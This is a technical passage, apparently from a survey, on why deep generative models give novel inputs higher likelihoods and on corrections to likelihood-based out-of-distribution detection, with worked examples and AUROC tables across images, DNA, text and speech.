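$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log p(x)] = H(p) - H(q) - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

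Novel data score higher on average whenever their entropy is lower than that of the familiar data by more than the KL divergence.

For example, let familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and let novel inputs follow a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation. In nats, the units of natural logarithms, the terms are:

| Term | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
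| $H(p) - H(q)$ | $3072 \log 2$ | 2,129 |
| $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ | $1536\,(0.25 - 1 + \log 4)$ | 977 |
| Gap | | 1,152 |

So under the exact density, novel inputs score 1,152 nats higher on average than familiar ones. The difference in log density between a random novel input and a random familiar one has a variance of 1,632, which is tiny compared with the square of 1,152. Chebyshev's inequality, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use for this kind of comparison, then implies that the novel input scores higher in at least 99.8% of pairs. The AUROC of the likelihood score is therefore practically zero.

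Yet the two groups are easy to tell apart by length. Familiar vectors have a length of about 55 and novel ones about 28, with standard deviations below 1, so rejecting every vector shorter than 40 would separate them almost without error.

The equation also implies that the paradox can occur in at most one direction for a given pair of distributions. If the two distributions swap roles, the gap becomes $H(q) - H(p) - \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. The two gaps add up to $-\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, which is never positive, so they cannot both be positive. In the example, the more spread-out inputs score 4,608 nats lower than the narrower ones under the density of the narrower ones.

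### Typical sets

Samples of $p$ almost never fall near the centre, even though the density is higher there, because probability is density times volume and there is very little volume near the centre. They lie in a thin shell of radius 55. Samples of $q$ lie in a second shell with half the radius and half the thickness. The density $p$ is about $e^{1152}$ times higher in this inner shell, but the volume is smaller by a factor of $2^{3072}$, or about $e^{2129}$, so a sample of $p$ is about $e^{977}$ times less likely to fall there than in the outer shell.

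The outer shell is the typical set of $p$. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, define it through the entropy. For single inputs, it consists of every $x$ with

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H(p)\big| \le \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$. For the standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the left side is half the absolute difference between $\lVert x \rVert^2$ and $d$. The centre has the highest density of all, 1,536 nats above that of a typical sample, and is far outside the typical set.

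They suggest that, like points near the centre, house numbers have high density under a model trained on CIFAR-10 but lie outside its typical set. This fits the observation that such a model never generates images resembling house numbers. Of the images they tested on a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, an all-black one had the highest density, but they never saw the model generate one.

Wang and colleagues point out that the analogy with the Gaussian may not hold for natural images, because log densities are known to concentrate around their average only for certain kinds of distribution. If the log densities of natural images were spread broadly, there would be no thin shell to test against.

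Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the choice of the typical set is itself arbitrary. In 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, all heads is the single most probable sequence, almost a trillion times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 heads. It is outside the typical set because there are about $2 \times 10^{23}$ sequences with 75 heads, which together are far more probable. But one could replace one of those sequences in the set with all heads. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, and all heads would count as familiar.

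The objection is sound but limited. A run of 100 heads is suspicious because another source, such as a coin with two heads, would produce it much more often. Falling outside the typical set is evidence of novelty only if novel inputs tend to fall outside it.

### The case for model error

Zhang and colleagues also reject the idea that the true density of house numbers is high. They argue that the process that produced CIFAR-10 would never yield a house number. The two distributions would then have disjoint supports, meaning that no image is possible under both. The true ID density would be zero at every house number, so any high density there would have to be a model error, and a perfect model would separate the two data sets completely. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem agree. With disjoint supports, the KL divergence is infinite, and no difference in entropy can outweigh it.

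A very small error in the model could make novel images more likely than familiar ones. Suppose that the familiar distribution is uniform over a million images, and that a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 novel images, spread evenly. Each novel image then has a probability of 1 in a million, while each familiar image has 0.99 in a million. The average log probability of the familiar images falls by only 0.01 nats, which would be easy to overlook. With only 100 novel images, moving 0.01% of the probability would give each of them the same 1 in a million, and the average would fall by 0.0001 nats.

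In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an autoregressive model, PixelCNN++, with a penalty on the density of novel images. It still gave familiar images a high likelihood. So a model can fit the data about equally well without the error, but ordinary training does not produce such a model.

Some of their arguments against overlapping supports are weaker. They point out that no detector can be perfect if the supports overlap, but the two Gaussians above overlap everywhere, and a cut-off at length 40 would practically never make a mistake. They also consider it implausible that a wrong model could detect novelties better than the true density, but this happened in a test where one Glow model served as the true distribution and a second learned from its samples. The AUROC against faces was 96% with the true density and 98% with the second model. This is possible because the ideal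 score is a ratio of two densities, and an inaccurate ID density can happen to be closer to that ratio than the true one.

Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports are disjoint, because even the slightest Gaussian noise would give every image a positive density. That noise would make the supports overlap, but it doesn't explain why house numbers should score higher, because a positive density can still be extremely small. For example, if the closest possible CIFAR-10 photograph differs from a house number by 10% of the brightness range in each color channel of every pixel, and the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256, the log density at the house number is roughly a million nats lower than at the photograph.

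Other papers show how particular kinds of model error arise. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives the example of fitting a Gaussian to data with no points near zero. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of about 0, so its density is highest where there are no data. Flows have a related problem with separate clusters. A flow deforms its Gaussian continuously and cannot split it, so some density remains between the clusters. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) trained small flows on points from two clusters and scored novel points between them. With one Gaussian as the starting distribution, the average log density of the novel points was −4.87, close to the −3.25 of familiar points. With two Gaussians, it fell to −40.11. But clusters cannot fully explain the paradox, because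 it persisted when they trained on a single class of clothing.

### Flows and local pixel correlations

Model error alone does not explain why a model of CIFAR-10 photographs gives too much density to house numbers when the reverse does not happen. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) attribute this to their finding that flows mostly learn correlations between nearby pixels and general ways of transforming images, which are much the same for any set of photographs. Changing the architecture to favour image content improved detection.

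A simple case shows how this raises the density of smooth images. Suppose a model predicts each pixel value from its neighbours, and its errors on familiar photographs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels. A smoother image is easier to predict, so its errors have a standard deviation of 5. The log density of an error $e$ is $-e^2/200$ plus a constant. The first term averages −0.5 for the familiar photographs and −0.125 for the smoother image. Over 3,072 values, the difference of 0.375 adds up to 1,152 nats, whether the smoother image shows a truck or a digit. The gap matches the one in the Gaussian example because the errors, divided by 10, follow the two Gaussians used there.

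Glow's figures support this account. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389 bits per dimension to encode images of house numbers, only 0.33 more than a model trained on house numbers, which uses 2.057. Most of what the CIFAR-10 model learned from animals and vehicles must apply to house numbers as well.

Convolutional layers process small neighbourhoods of pixels, which encourages a network to rely on local patterns. Zhang and colleagues report that Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced these layers in Glow with fully connected ones in 2020. Detection improved on the data sets that had shown the paradox even though the likelihoods became worse, so better likelihoods do not guarantee better detection.

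If local patterns dominate the density, likelihood should be a poor measure of novelty when familiar and unfamiliar images share those patterns. Wang and colleagues tested this using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and unrelated classes from CIFAR-100, which is drawn from the same larger collection of photographs, as the novelties. The AUROC was 49% for an autoregressive model and 56% for a Gaussian. Both are close to the 50% expected by chance, so the unfamiliar images no longer tended to get higher likelihoods, but likelihood could barely detect them.

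### High density with almost no mass

Kamkari and colleagues use intrinsic dimension to explain how a model can give novel images a high density without generating them. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which data vary around a given point. Images of simple things vary in fewer ways, so they have a lower intrinsic dimension even if they have as many pixels as images of complex things.

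Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar one is a thin sheet, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third. The novel one is a needle, with $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The model gives the needle a small share $\delta$ of the probability. The density at the centre of the needle exceeds that at the centre of the sheet roughly when $\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$. With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the figures are:

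| | Sheet (familiar) | Needle (novel) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability mass | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Volume, up to a constant | $\sigma^2\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ | $\sigma\varepsilon^2 = 10^{-8}$ |
| Density at the centre | 634 | 6,349 |

The needle has ten times the density but only a thousandth of the mass, so only one sample in a thousand would come from it. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, a far smaller share would give the same density.

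The novel data have to be simpler for this to happen. If the needle is familiar instead, and the novel sheet has a thousandth of the mass, the density at the centre of the sheet is about ten million times lower than at the centre of the needle. A large region can only have a high density if it also has a large mass, and a model that gave the sheet that much mass would regularly generate novel images.

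We can do a similar rough calculation for Glow. The model trained on house numbers needs 2.057 bits per dimension for them, or about 6,300 bits per image, so there are effectively at most about $2^{6300}$ different house-number images. The model trained on CIFAR-10 needs about 7,300 bits for each house-number image, which corresponds to a probability of $2^{-7300}$. The total probability of all house-number images under that model is therefore roughly $2^{-1000}$. This treats the images as equally probable, but it shows that a model can assign each house number a higher likelihood than a typical photograph and still never produce one. Removing so little probability mass would not measurably change the likelihood of familiar images, which fits Zhang and colleagues' argument.

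Volume explains how the high density is possible, but not why it occurs exactly where house numbers lie. For that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the finding that flows learn local patterns. They suspect that other density models do much the same. (They also built a detector that combines the density with an estimate of intrinsic dimension.)

### Rankings that change with the coordinates

Recoding data reversibly changes their densities, and Le Lan and Dinh apply this to the paradox. In the 3,072-dimensional example, one can describe each input by its length and direction instead of its 3,072 coordinates. The density of the length $r$ under $p$ is proportional to

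$$r^{3071}\, e^{-r^2/2}$$

which peaks at about 55, the typical length of a familiar input. Directions are equally distributed in both groups and don't affect the gap. In these coordinates, novel inputs score 977 nats lower than familiar ones on average, when before they scored 1,152 nats higher.

In the entropy equation, the KL divergence is an average of a density ratio, so it is 977 in any coordinates. The entropies do depend on the coordinates, and recoding reduces the difference between them from 2,129 to 0.7. The paradox therefore depends on the entropy difference, which changes with the coordinates.

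Le Lan and Dinh prove that holding the overall distribution fixed doesn't solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, some reversible recoding leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier. A flow that turns its training images into a perfect Gaussian may therefore still place a particular typical image far out and an anomalous one in the middle of the data. Typical sets have the same weakness because they too depend only on the density.

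The problem appears in an image whose pixels are almost all black or near-black, with a few white ones and even fewer of one dark shade of grey. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but white and black have the same density, about $10^{-3}$, because the many dark pixels are spread over a larger range of colours. The dark grey pixels have the lowest density, $10^{-4}$, so scoring by the exact density singles them out instead.

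However, this argument doesn't identify the cause of the failure with house numbers, because nobody chose the usual pixel coordinates to make house numbers look familiar. Zhang and colleagues add that a density of zero remains zero under any recoding, so the argument doesn't apply if the familiar and unfamiliar data have disjoint supports.

### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations are compatible. The entropy equation holds for any density, including one a model has learned. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to its own samples. Estimation error isn't needed to explain this result, because the model's density is exact for its own samples. The result is possible because the digits occupy a region with very little probability mass, and local pixel correlations may explain the high density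 there.

The disagreement is over whether the true density of familiar photographs is also high for images of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is not, in which case a good enough model would not show the paradox, but if they are wrong, the paradox would persist even in a better model.

Experiments on photographs cannot directly test whether a model is right to give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood, because nobody knows the true density of photographs. Wang and colleagues instead used a VAE as the true distribution and trained two other models on 80,000 of its samples. They created novel images by setting half of the VAE's code to zero, which should give them a higher true density than familiar ones. PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model both gave the novel images higher scores on average, but the energy-based model's scores for the two groups overlapped far more than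 the true scores did. A model can therefore be correct when it scores unfamiliar images higher, and a model that does so less may be less accurate.

Model error still seems the better explanation for house numbers. Under the entropy equation, a perfect density could also give them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs, but only if the true distribution of those photographs gives house numbers an appreciable density, and there is little reason to think it does.

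### What newer models add

More recent models have not removed the paradox. Kamkari and colleagues found it in diffusion models, both for clothing and digits and for colour photographs. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks, and got these AUROCs for the plain likelihood score:

| Familiar data | Novel data | AUROC |
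|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.56% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 99.67% |
| CelebA | House numbers | 1.63% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 87.97% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 97.86% |

The two directions for CIFAR-10 and house numbers differ as the entropy equation would suggest. The fourth row is more surprising, because Glow assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and ResFlow does the opposite. Entropy is a property of the data, so the change probably comes from the model, which is further evidence that the architecture matters. However, Kim and Yoon also enlarged the images and copied the grey channel into three colour channels, which may have contributed to the change.

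They tested the role of entropy more directly by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers but not to the familiar images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 reversed the ranking, raising AUROC from near zero to almost 100%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this standard deviation is between two and three brightness levels out of 256, too little to hide a digit.

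The result fits the entropy explanation, since noise makes images more varied. It fits the local-correlation explanation equally well, because noise makes each pixel harder to predict from its neighbours. The noise also makes the novel images differ from the familiar ones in a new way, which may increase the KL divergence, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

Kim and Yoon also cite their 2026 study with Phee on why the paradox rarely appears in tabular data. A table row usually has far fewer values than an image and no neighbouring pixels that predict one another, so small differences in predictability add up less.

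## Ways of correcting a likelihood score

A likelihood score fails mainly because simple images get high densities regardless of what they show. Most remedies keep the density model and combine its log density with another number, such as the log density under a second model, the image's compressed file size, or an estimate of how many ways the image could vary. Another approach fits the density model to a network's features instead of pixels.

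### Dividing by a background model

Much of an input's log density comes from parts that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share, such as the black area around a handwritten digit. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call these parts the background and everything else the semantic part. If the two are independent, the log density is the sum of a term for each. Their correction subtracts the log density under a background model $p_0$, which should have learned only the background:

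$$\text{LR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

If both models give the background the same density, its terms cancel and only the semantic part affects the score.

To train $p_0$, Ren and colleagues make noisy copies of the training data. They change each pixel or letter, with a small probability $\mu$, to a different value chosen at random. This breaks up shapes and long patterns but roughly preserves how common each value is. They then train a model of the same architecture on the copies, usually with a penalty on large weights.

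The method was developed to identify bacteria from DNA, where many sequences come from uncatalogued species. The familiar data were fragments of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, and the novelties came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The plain likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, which is a poor indicator of whether a fragment is novel.

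If G and C each make up 30% of the familiar letters, A and T each make up 20%, and the model has learned only these frequencies, a fragment with 75% G and C has a log density 25 nats higher than one with 50%. With $\mu = 0.1$, the frequencies in the noisy copies are 29.3% and 20.7%, so the background model gives a difference of 22 nats, and subtracting it leaves only about 3. With $\mu = 0.75$, all four letters are equally common in the copies, so subtraction leaves the full 25 nats. With $\mu = 0$, the two models are the same and every input scores zero. The noise level therefore needs tuning, and Ren and colleagues tuned it on 60 other classes, discovered between 2011 and 2016.

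The AUROCs on the DNA task were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 62.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 75.5% |
| MSP | 63.4% |
| MSP, average of 20 classifiers | 69.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 52.5% |

The classifiers were small, with a single convolutional layer, so stronger ones might have narrowed the gap. When images of clothing were the familiar data and handwritten digits were the novelties, the ratio raised AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4%.

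The correction can fail badly when the familiar and novel datasets are swapped. Kim and Yoon found that it cut AUROC from 97.9% to 8.7% when digits were the familiar data and clothing was the novel data. The background model was trained on noisy digits, which look nothing like clothing. Both models were therefore extrapolating, so the difference between their scores could easily have the wrong sign.

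### Allowing for compressed size

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested whether making an image simpler raises its likelihood. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at every step. Across 12 data sets, the log-likelihood under such models had a correlation of −0.9 or stronger with the size of the compressed image.

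Their correction uses the size directly. With $L(x)$ as the number of bits that a lossless compressor such as PNG needs for the image, the score is

$$C(x) = \log_2 p(x) + L(x)$$

(Their paper reverses the sign, so it subtracts the size, and a higher score means a more novel image.) A simple image has a high density but a small file, so adding the file size raises its score only a little. For example, a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 needed 1.19 bits per value for house numbers and 2.21 for CIFAR-10 test images. If a compressor needed 2 and 3.5 bits, the scores would be 0.81 and 1.29, and the CIFAR-10 images would correctly score higher.

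This is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that needs $L(x)$ bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$, so

$$C(x) = \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{2^{-L(x)}}$$

The compressor replaces the background model and needs no training. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) treats the compressed size as an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the image.

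These are AUROCs for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, using a compressor called FLIF:

| Images scored | Likelihood | With compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 62.1% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4% | 61.8% |

The last row should be close to 50%, because those images are familiar. It is higher because Serrà and colleagues took the scores for familiar images from the training set, which the model had already seen. This probably also inflates the 73.6% for CIFAR-100. With PixelCNN++, the corrected score reached only 53.5% on CIFAR-100 and 51.4% on the CIFAR-10 test images, so it hardly detected the new classes. File size helps little when both sets contain equally complex photographs.

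The choice of compressor can also greatly affect detection. For a Glow model trained on clothing, AUROC against handwritten digits was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000.

### Corrections that make a good score worse

Corrections usually face the pairs of data sets on which the likelihood fails. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, argue that a correction should also do at least as well as the likelihood where the likelihood already works. Several papers have tested both directions for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, with these AUROCs:

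| Familiar data | Source and model | Likelihood | Background ratio | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ren and colleagues, PixelCNN++ | 9.5% | 93.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Kim and Yoon, ResFlow | 2.6% | 85.1% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Kamkari and colleagues, flow | 6.3% | 29.9% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues, VAE | 24.9% | 29.8% | 75.7% |
| House numbers | Kim and Yoon, ResFlow | 99.7% | 96.4% | 99.1% |
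| House numbers | Kamkari and colleagues, flow | 98.7% | 30.2% | 77.1% |
| House numbers | Li and colleagues, VAE | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.3% |

The background ratio ranges from 29.8% to 93.1% on the same pair, probably because the result depends on the type of model and on how the background model was trained. The compressed size varies less, but neither correction improves on the likelihood in the last three rows. CIFAR-10 photographs are more complex than house numbers and compress to larger files, so correcting for size offsets some of the low density that would have marked them as novel.

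Li and colleagues' own score avoids this by penalising images that are either simpler or more complex than the typical familiar image. They count the components needed to reconstruct an image at a fixed quality, and the bonus is largest when this count matches that of the typical familiar image. They also replace the standard Gaussian over the VAE's codes with a distribution fitted to the codes of the training images. AUROC against house numbers rose from 24.9% to 94.5%, and stayed at 99.9% when the familiar and novel datasets were swapped.

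They offer a proof that the score does at least as well as the likelihood, but the proof concerns the gap between the average scores for familiar and novel inputs. A larger gap does not guarantee a higher AUROC, because doubling any score doubles a positive gap but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. In their ten main tests, however, the score never had a lower AUROC than the likelihood.

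### Testing for typicality

A likelihood score can also reject inputs whose density is suspiciously high. Nalisnick and colleagues do this with a test for batches of $M$ inputs, which compares their average negative log density with the entropy $H$ of the model:

$$T = \left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right|$$

"Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality" scores a batch of $M$ inputs by $T$, the absolute difference between the batch's average negative log density and the model's entropy $H$. The paper estimates $H$ by averaging the negative log density over the training set, which worked better than averaging over samples from the model. The threshold is the 99th percentile of $T$ across many batches of size $M$ drawn from held-out familiar data. A batch with a higher $T$ counts as novel.

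The table shows the share of novel batches that the test detected with Glow models. The test wrongly rejected about 1% to 2% of familiar batches.

| Familiar and novel data | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing, digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation but not systematic differences. Suppose log densities have a standard deviation of 1 for both familiar and novel inputs, and the novel average is 2 higher. A test with a threshold that rejects 1% of familiar inputs then detects 28% of single novel inputs, 60% of pairs and over 99.9% of batches of ten.

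These figures assume that every input in the batch is novel. If only one in ten is, the average shifts by 0.2 instead of 2, and the test detects about 3% of such batches. The test is therefore better suited to detecting a change in a whole data source, such as a camera replacement, than to rejecting occasional odd images.

One can score a single image by the negative distance between its log density and the average log density of familiar images. Kim and Yoon found that this raised AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 2.6% to 88.7%, but lowered it for CIFAR-10 against faces from 63.5% to 36.3%. Many faces had log densities near that average, so they scored like familiar images.

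No batch size helps if the novel inputs have the same average log density as the familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs almost the same distribution of log densities as the faces. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, even batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images were detected only about 20% of the time.

### Thresholds on likelihood and dimension

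A region can have high density but almost no probability mass if its local intrinsic dimension is low, as in the example of the needle and the sheet. Kamkari and colleagues therefore also estimate this dimension. Their detector accepts an input only if its log density and local dimension are both above their thresholds.

A flow turns a Gaussian vector into an image. The local dimension is the number of perpendicular directions in which a small step in the vector moves the image by more than a cut-off. For a diffusion model, Kamkari and colleagues add slight noise to the image many times and record the direction in which the model would move each copy to remove the noise. Images do not normally vary in these directions, so subtracting their number from the number of pixel values gives the local dimension. Kamkari and colleagues choose the cut-offs so that the estimates agree with those from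 a simpler method applied to the training images.

| Familiar and novel data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, digits | 7.3% | 95.1% | 24.0% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 6.3% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, faces | 39.1% | 65.5% | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The AUROCs for the combined detector somewhat overstate its performance. Two thresholds do not give a single ranking, so Kamkari and colleagues try every pair and keep the best result at each error rate, which requires the novel data. The combined figure can never be lower than the likelihood's, because the dimension threshold can be set so low that it rejects nothing. It also can't be much below 50%, since even replacing the dimension with a random number would give about 50%. The 65.5% for faces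 is therefore best compared with 50%, not with the likelihood's 39.1%. The results for house numbers and digits are much too high for this effect to explain.

In practice, both thresholds have to be set from familiar data. If each rejects 2.5% of familiar inputs, for example, together they reject at most 5%, but the best way to divide that 5% between them depends on the novel inputs.

Kamkari and colleagues tested other corrections for diffusion models. One adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it and measures how well the result matches the original. It reached 87.6% on house numbers and 63.0% on faces, slightly below the dual threshold. It uses a separate pretrained network to compare the images.

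### Adding noise to unfamiliar-looking images

Kim and Yoon found that adding a little noise to only the novel images reversed the ranking of the likelihoods. The novel images aren't known in advance, so their method, SPEM, adds more noise the less an image resembles the training data. It extracts features with a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and sets $\lambda$ to the highest cosine similarity between the input's features and those of any training image. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of $0.4\,(1 - \lambda)$ and uses the flow's log density for the noisy image as the score. A similarity of 0.95 gives a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.7 gives 0.12.

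With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROCs were:

| Score | House numbers | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6% | 63.5% |
| SPEM | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| SPEM with the image left out | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Similarity $\lambda$ alone | 99.5% | 98.9% |

The third row scores pure noise, which is connected to the image only because its strength depends on $\lambda$. This score's success suggests that the flow mostly measures how much noise was added, and so recovers the similarity that set the noise level. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats similarity alone.

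They did find an advantage when they replaced $\lambda$ with less informative random values. With house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novelties, these values alone had an AUROC of 75.9%, and SPEM reached 81.6%. But the plain likelihood reached 99.7% on the same pair, so adding noise had removed most of what the flow could contribute.

### Fitting the density to features

If detection depends mostly on a network's features, it makes sense to fit the density to them directly. A classifier's features depend much less than pixels do on whether each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so a plain image doesn't get a high density merely because it is plain. Kamkari and colleagues note that Kirichenko's group in 2020 and Loaiza-Ganem's in 2022 fitted density models to features with this aim, using fully connected networks that do not favour local patterns.

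The density model can be very simple. The Mahalanobis score and GEM both use Gaussians, and the nearest-neighbour score is also a density estimate. If the nearest $k$ of $N$ training points lie within a distance $r$ of an input, and the features have $m$ dimensions, the density there is roughly

$$p(h) \approx \frac{k}{N\, V_m\, r^m}$$

where $V_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Ranking by distance is therefore the same as ranking by this density. Using the same pretrained features as SPEM, Kim and Yoon measured AUROCs of 97.1% on house numbers and 99.3% on faces for the nearest-neighbour score.

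The likelihood paradox can still occur in feature space. Suppose a class has 512 independent features with variance 1, and its mean lies at a distance of 10 from the origin. The squared distance of a familiar input from the class mean averages 512. If the features of novel inputs are centred on the origin with a standard deviation of 0.5, their squared distance from the class mean averages $100 + 512 \times 0.25 = 228$, so the Mahalanobis score ranks them as more familiar than the class's own members.

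This is the same failure as with the narrow Gaussian in pixel space, and is closely related to the Mahalanobis score's acceptance of images with small feature norms. Müller and Hein scale every feature vector to length one, which removes the differences in length that cause the failure. A typicality test on the distance would also work in this example, since 228 is far below the usual 512.

Features do not help if the network gives novel and familiar inputs the same features, as in the earlier example of dogs and cats.

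Few studies compare corrected likelihoods with scores from classifiers trained on labels, and most of the comparisons are indirect. Serrà and colleagues collected published results for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 99.1% and their own compressed-size correction had 95.0%, but Lee and colleagues had tuned that Mahalanobis score on other house numbers. With clothing as the familiar data and digits as the novelties, the correction did better, at 99.8% against 98.6% for Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-100 images, the correction reached 73.6%, well below the 87% that Liu and colleagues obtained from the energy score of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Pixel-based corrections can thus match classifiers on images with very different statistics, but there is little evidence that they do so on new classes of similar photographs.

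### Text and speech

A language model gives each token, a word or part of one, a probability based on the tokens before it. The usual summary for a text of $n$ tokens is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Low perplexity means the text was easy to predict, which is a poor guide to whether its subject is familiar. Common words and stock phrases lower perplexity, and names, numbers and unusual wording raise it. One word repeated a hundred times can have very low perplexity, much as a single-colour image has a very high density. Ren and colleagues suggest that their division into background and semantic parts also applies to text, with very common words as the background.

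For a model fine-tuned on a particular kind of text, the base model is a natural choice of background model. The score is the average log probability per token under the fine-tuned model minus the average under the base model. The two models share an architecture and a vocabulary, and both have learned grammar and common phrases, so the subtraction should cancel much of what makes a sentence easy to predict.

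Here are made-up figures for a model fine-tuned on questions to a bank:

| Question | Fine-tuned | Base | Perplexity | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual one about a declined card | −3.0 | −4.5 | 20.1 | 1.5 |
| "What time is it?" | −2.0 | −1.8 | 7.4 | −0.2 |

Perplexity ranks the question about the time as more familiar than the bank question because it is so ordinary. The ratio ranks the two correctly because fine-tuning made the bank question much more probable and the question about the time slightly less probable.

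Fine-tuning also teaches the model the style of its training text, so the ratio may make a question about a product the bank has never offered look familiar if it is phrased like the training text. If the fine-tuning was very light, the two models barely differ and the ratio is mostly noise.

The DNA task uses the same calculation with letters in place of words, and the ratio helped substantially there. It has helped less in speech. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a flow-based speech synthesiser to find mispronounced sounds in recordings of children, in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Likelihood had an AUROC of 64.1%, and comparing the likelihood under two conditions raised it only to 66.8%.

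Scores based on the path by which the flow turns speech into noise, which should be nearly straight for familiar speech, worked better. Straightness alone reached 51.6%, but comparing straightness under two conditions reached 73.8%. A score based on a speech recogniser, which learns to tell sounds apart, reached 91.5% on the same recordings.

### The guess behind each correction

Each correction, like any novelty score, amounts to a guess about the density of novel data. For the background model and the compressor, the guess is the density that the correction divides by. For any other score $s(x)$, the guess is a density proportional to $p(x)\,e^{-s(x)}$.

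The typicality score of a single input is $s(x) = -|\log p(x) + H|$, where $H$ is the model's entropy. If we treat this score as the log ratio of familiar to novel density, the novel density is constant where $p(x)$ is below its typical level $e^{-H}$, and proportional to $p(x)^2$ where $p(x)$ is above it. The score therefore suits novel inputs that are spread evenly over the improbable inputs and are also concentrated in the model's densest regions, even more than familiar inputs are.

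| Correction | Novelties it suits | Novelties it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Background model | Noisy versions of familiar inputs | Inputs unlike anything either model has seen |
| Compressed size | All kinds, especially simple ones | Photographs as complex as the familiar ones |
| Typicality | Inputs with unusually high or low density | Inputs with ordinary density |
| Likelihood and dimension | Improbable inputs, or ones that vary in few ways | Images that vary as much as familiar ones |
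| Feature density | Inputs spread evenly over feature space | Inputs whose features match a known class |
| Base language model | General text | New subjects in the familiar style |

Faces are a hard case for a model trained on CIFAR-10 because they are neither much simpler nor much more complex than the photographs in that dataset. Kim and Yoon's background ratio had an AUROC of 70.2% on them, Li and colleagues' score 71.2% and the dual threshold about 65%. The AUROC for correction by compressed size ranged from 47.9% in Kamkari and colleagues' tests to 86.3% in those of Serrà and colleagues. The pretrained features did far better, but using them also assumes that novelties will differ from familiar images in ways that help distinguish ImageNet's classes.

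## Which score does better on which model and which kind of novelty

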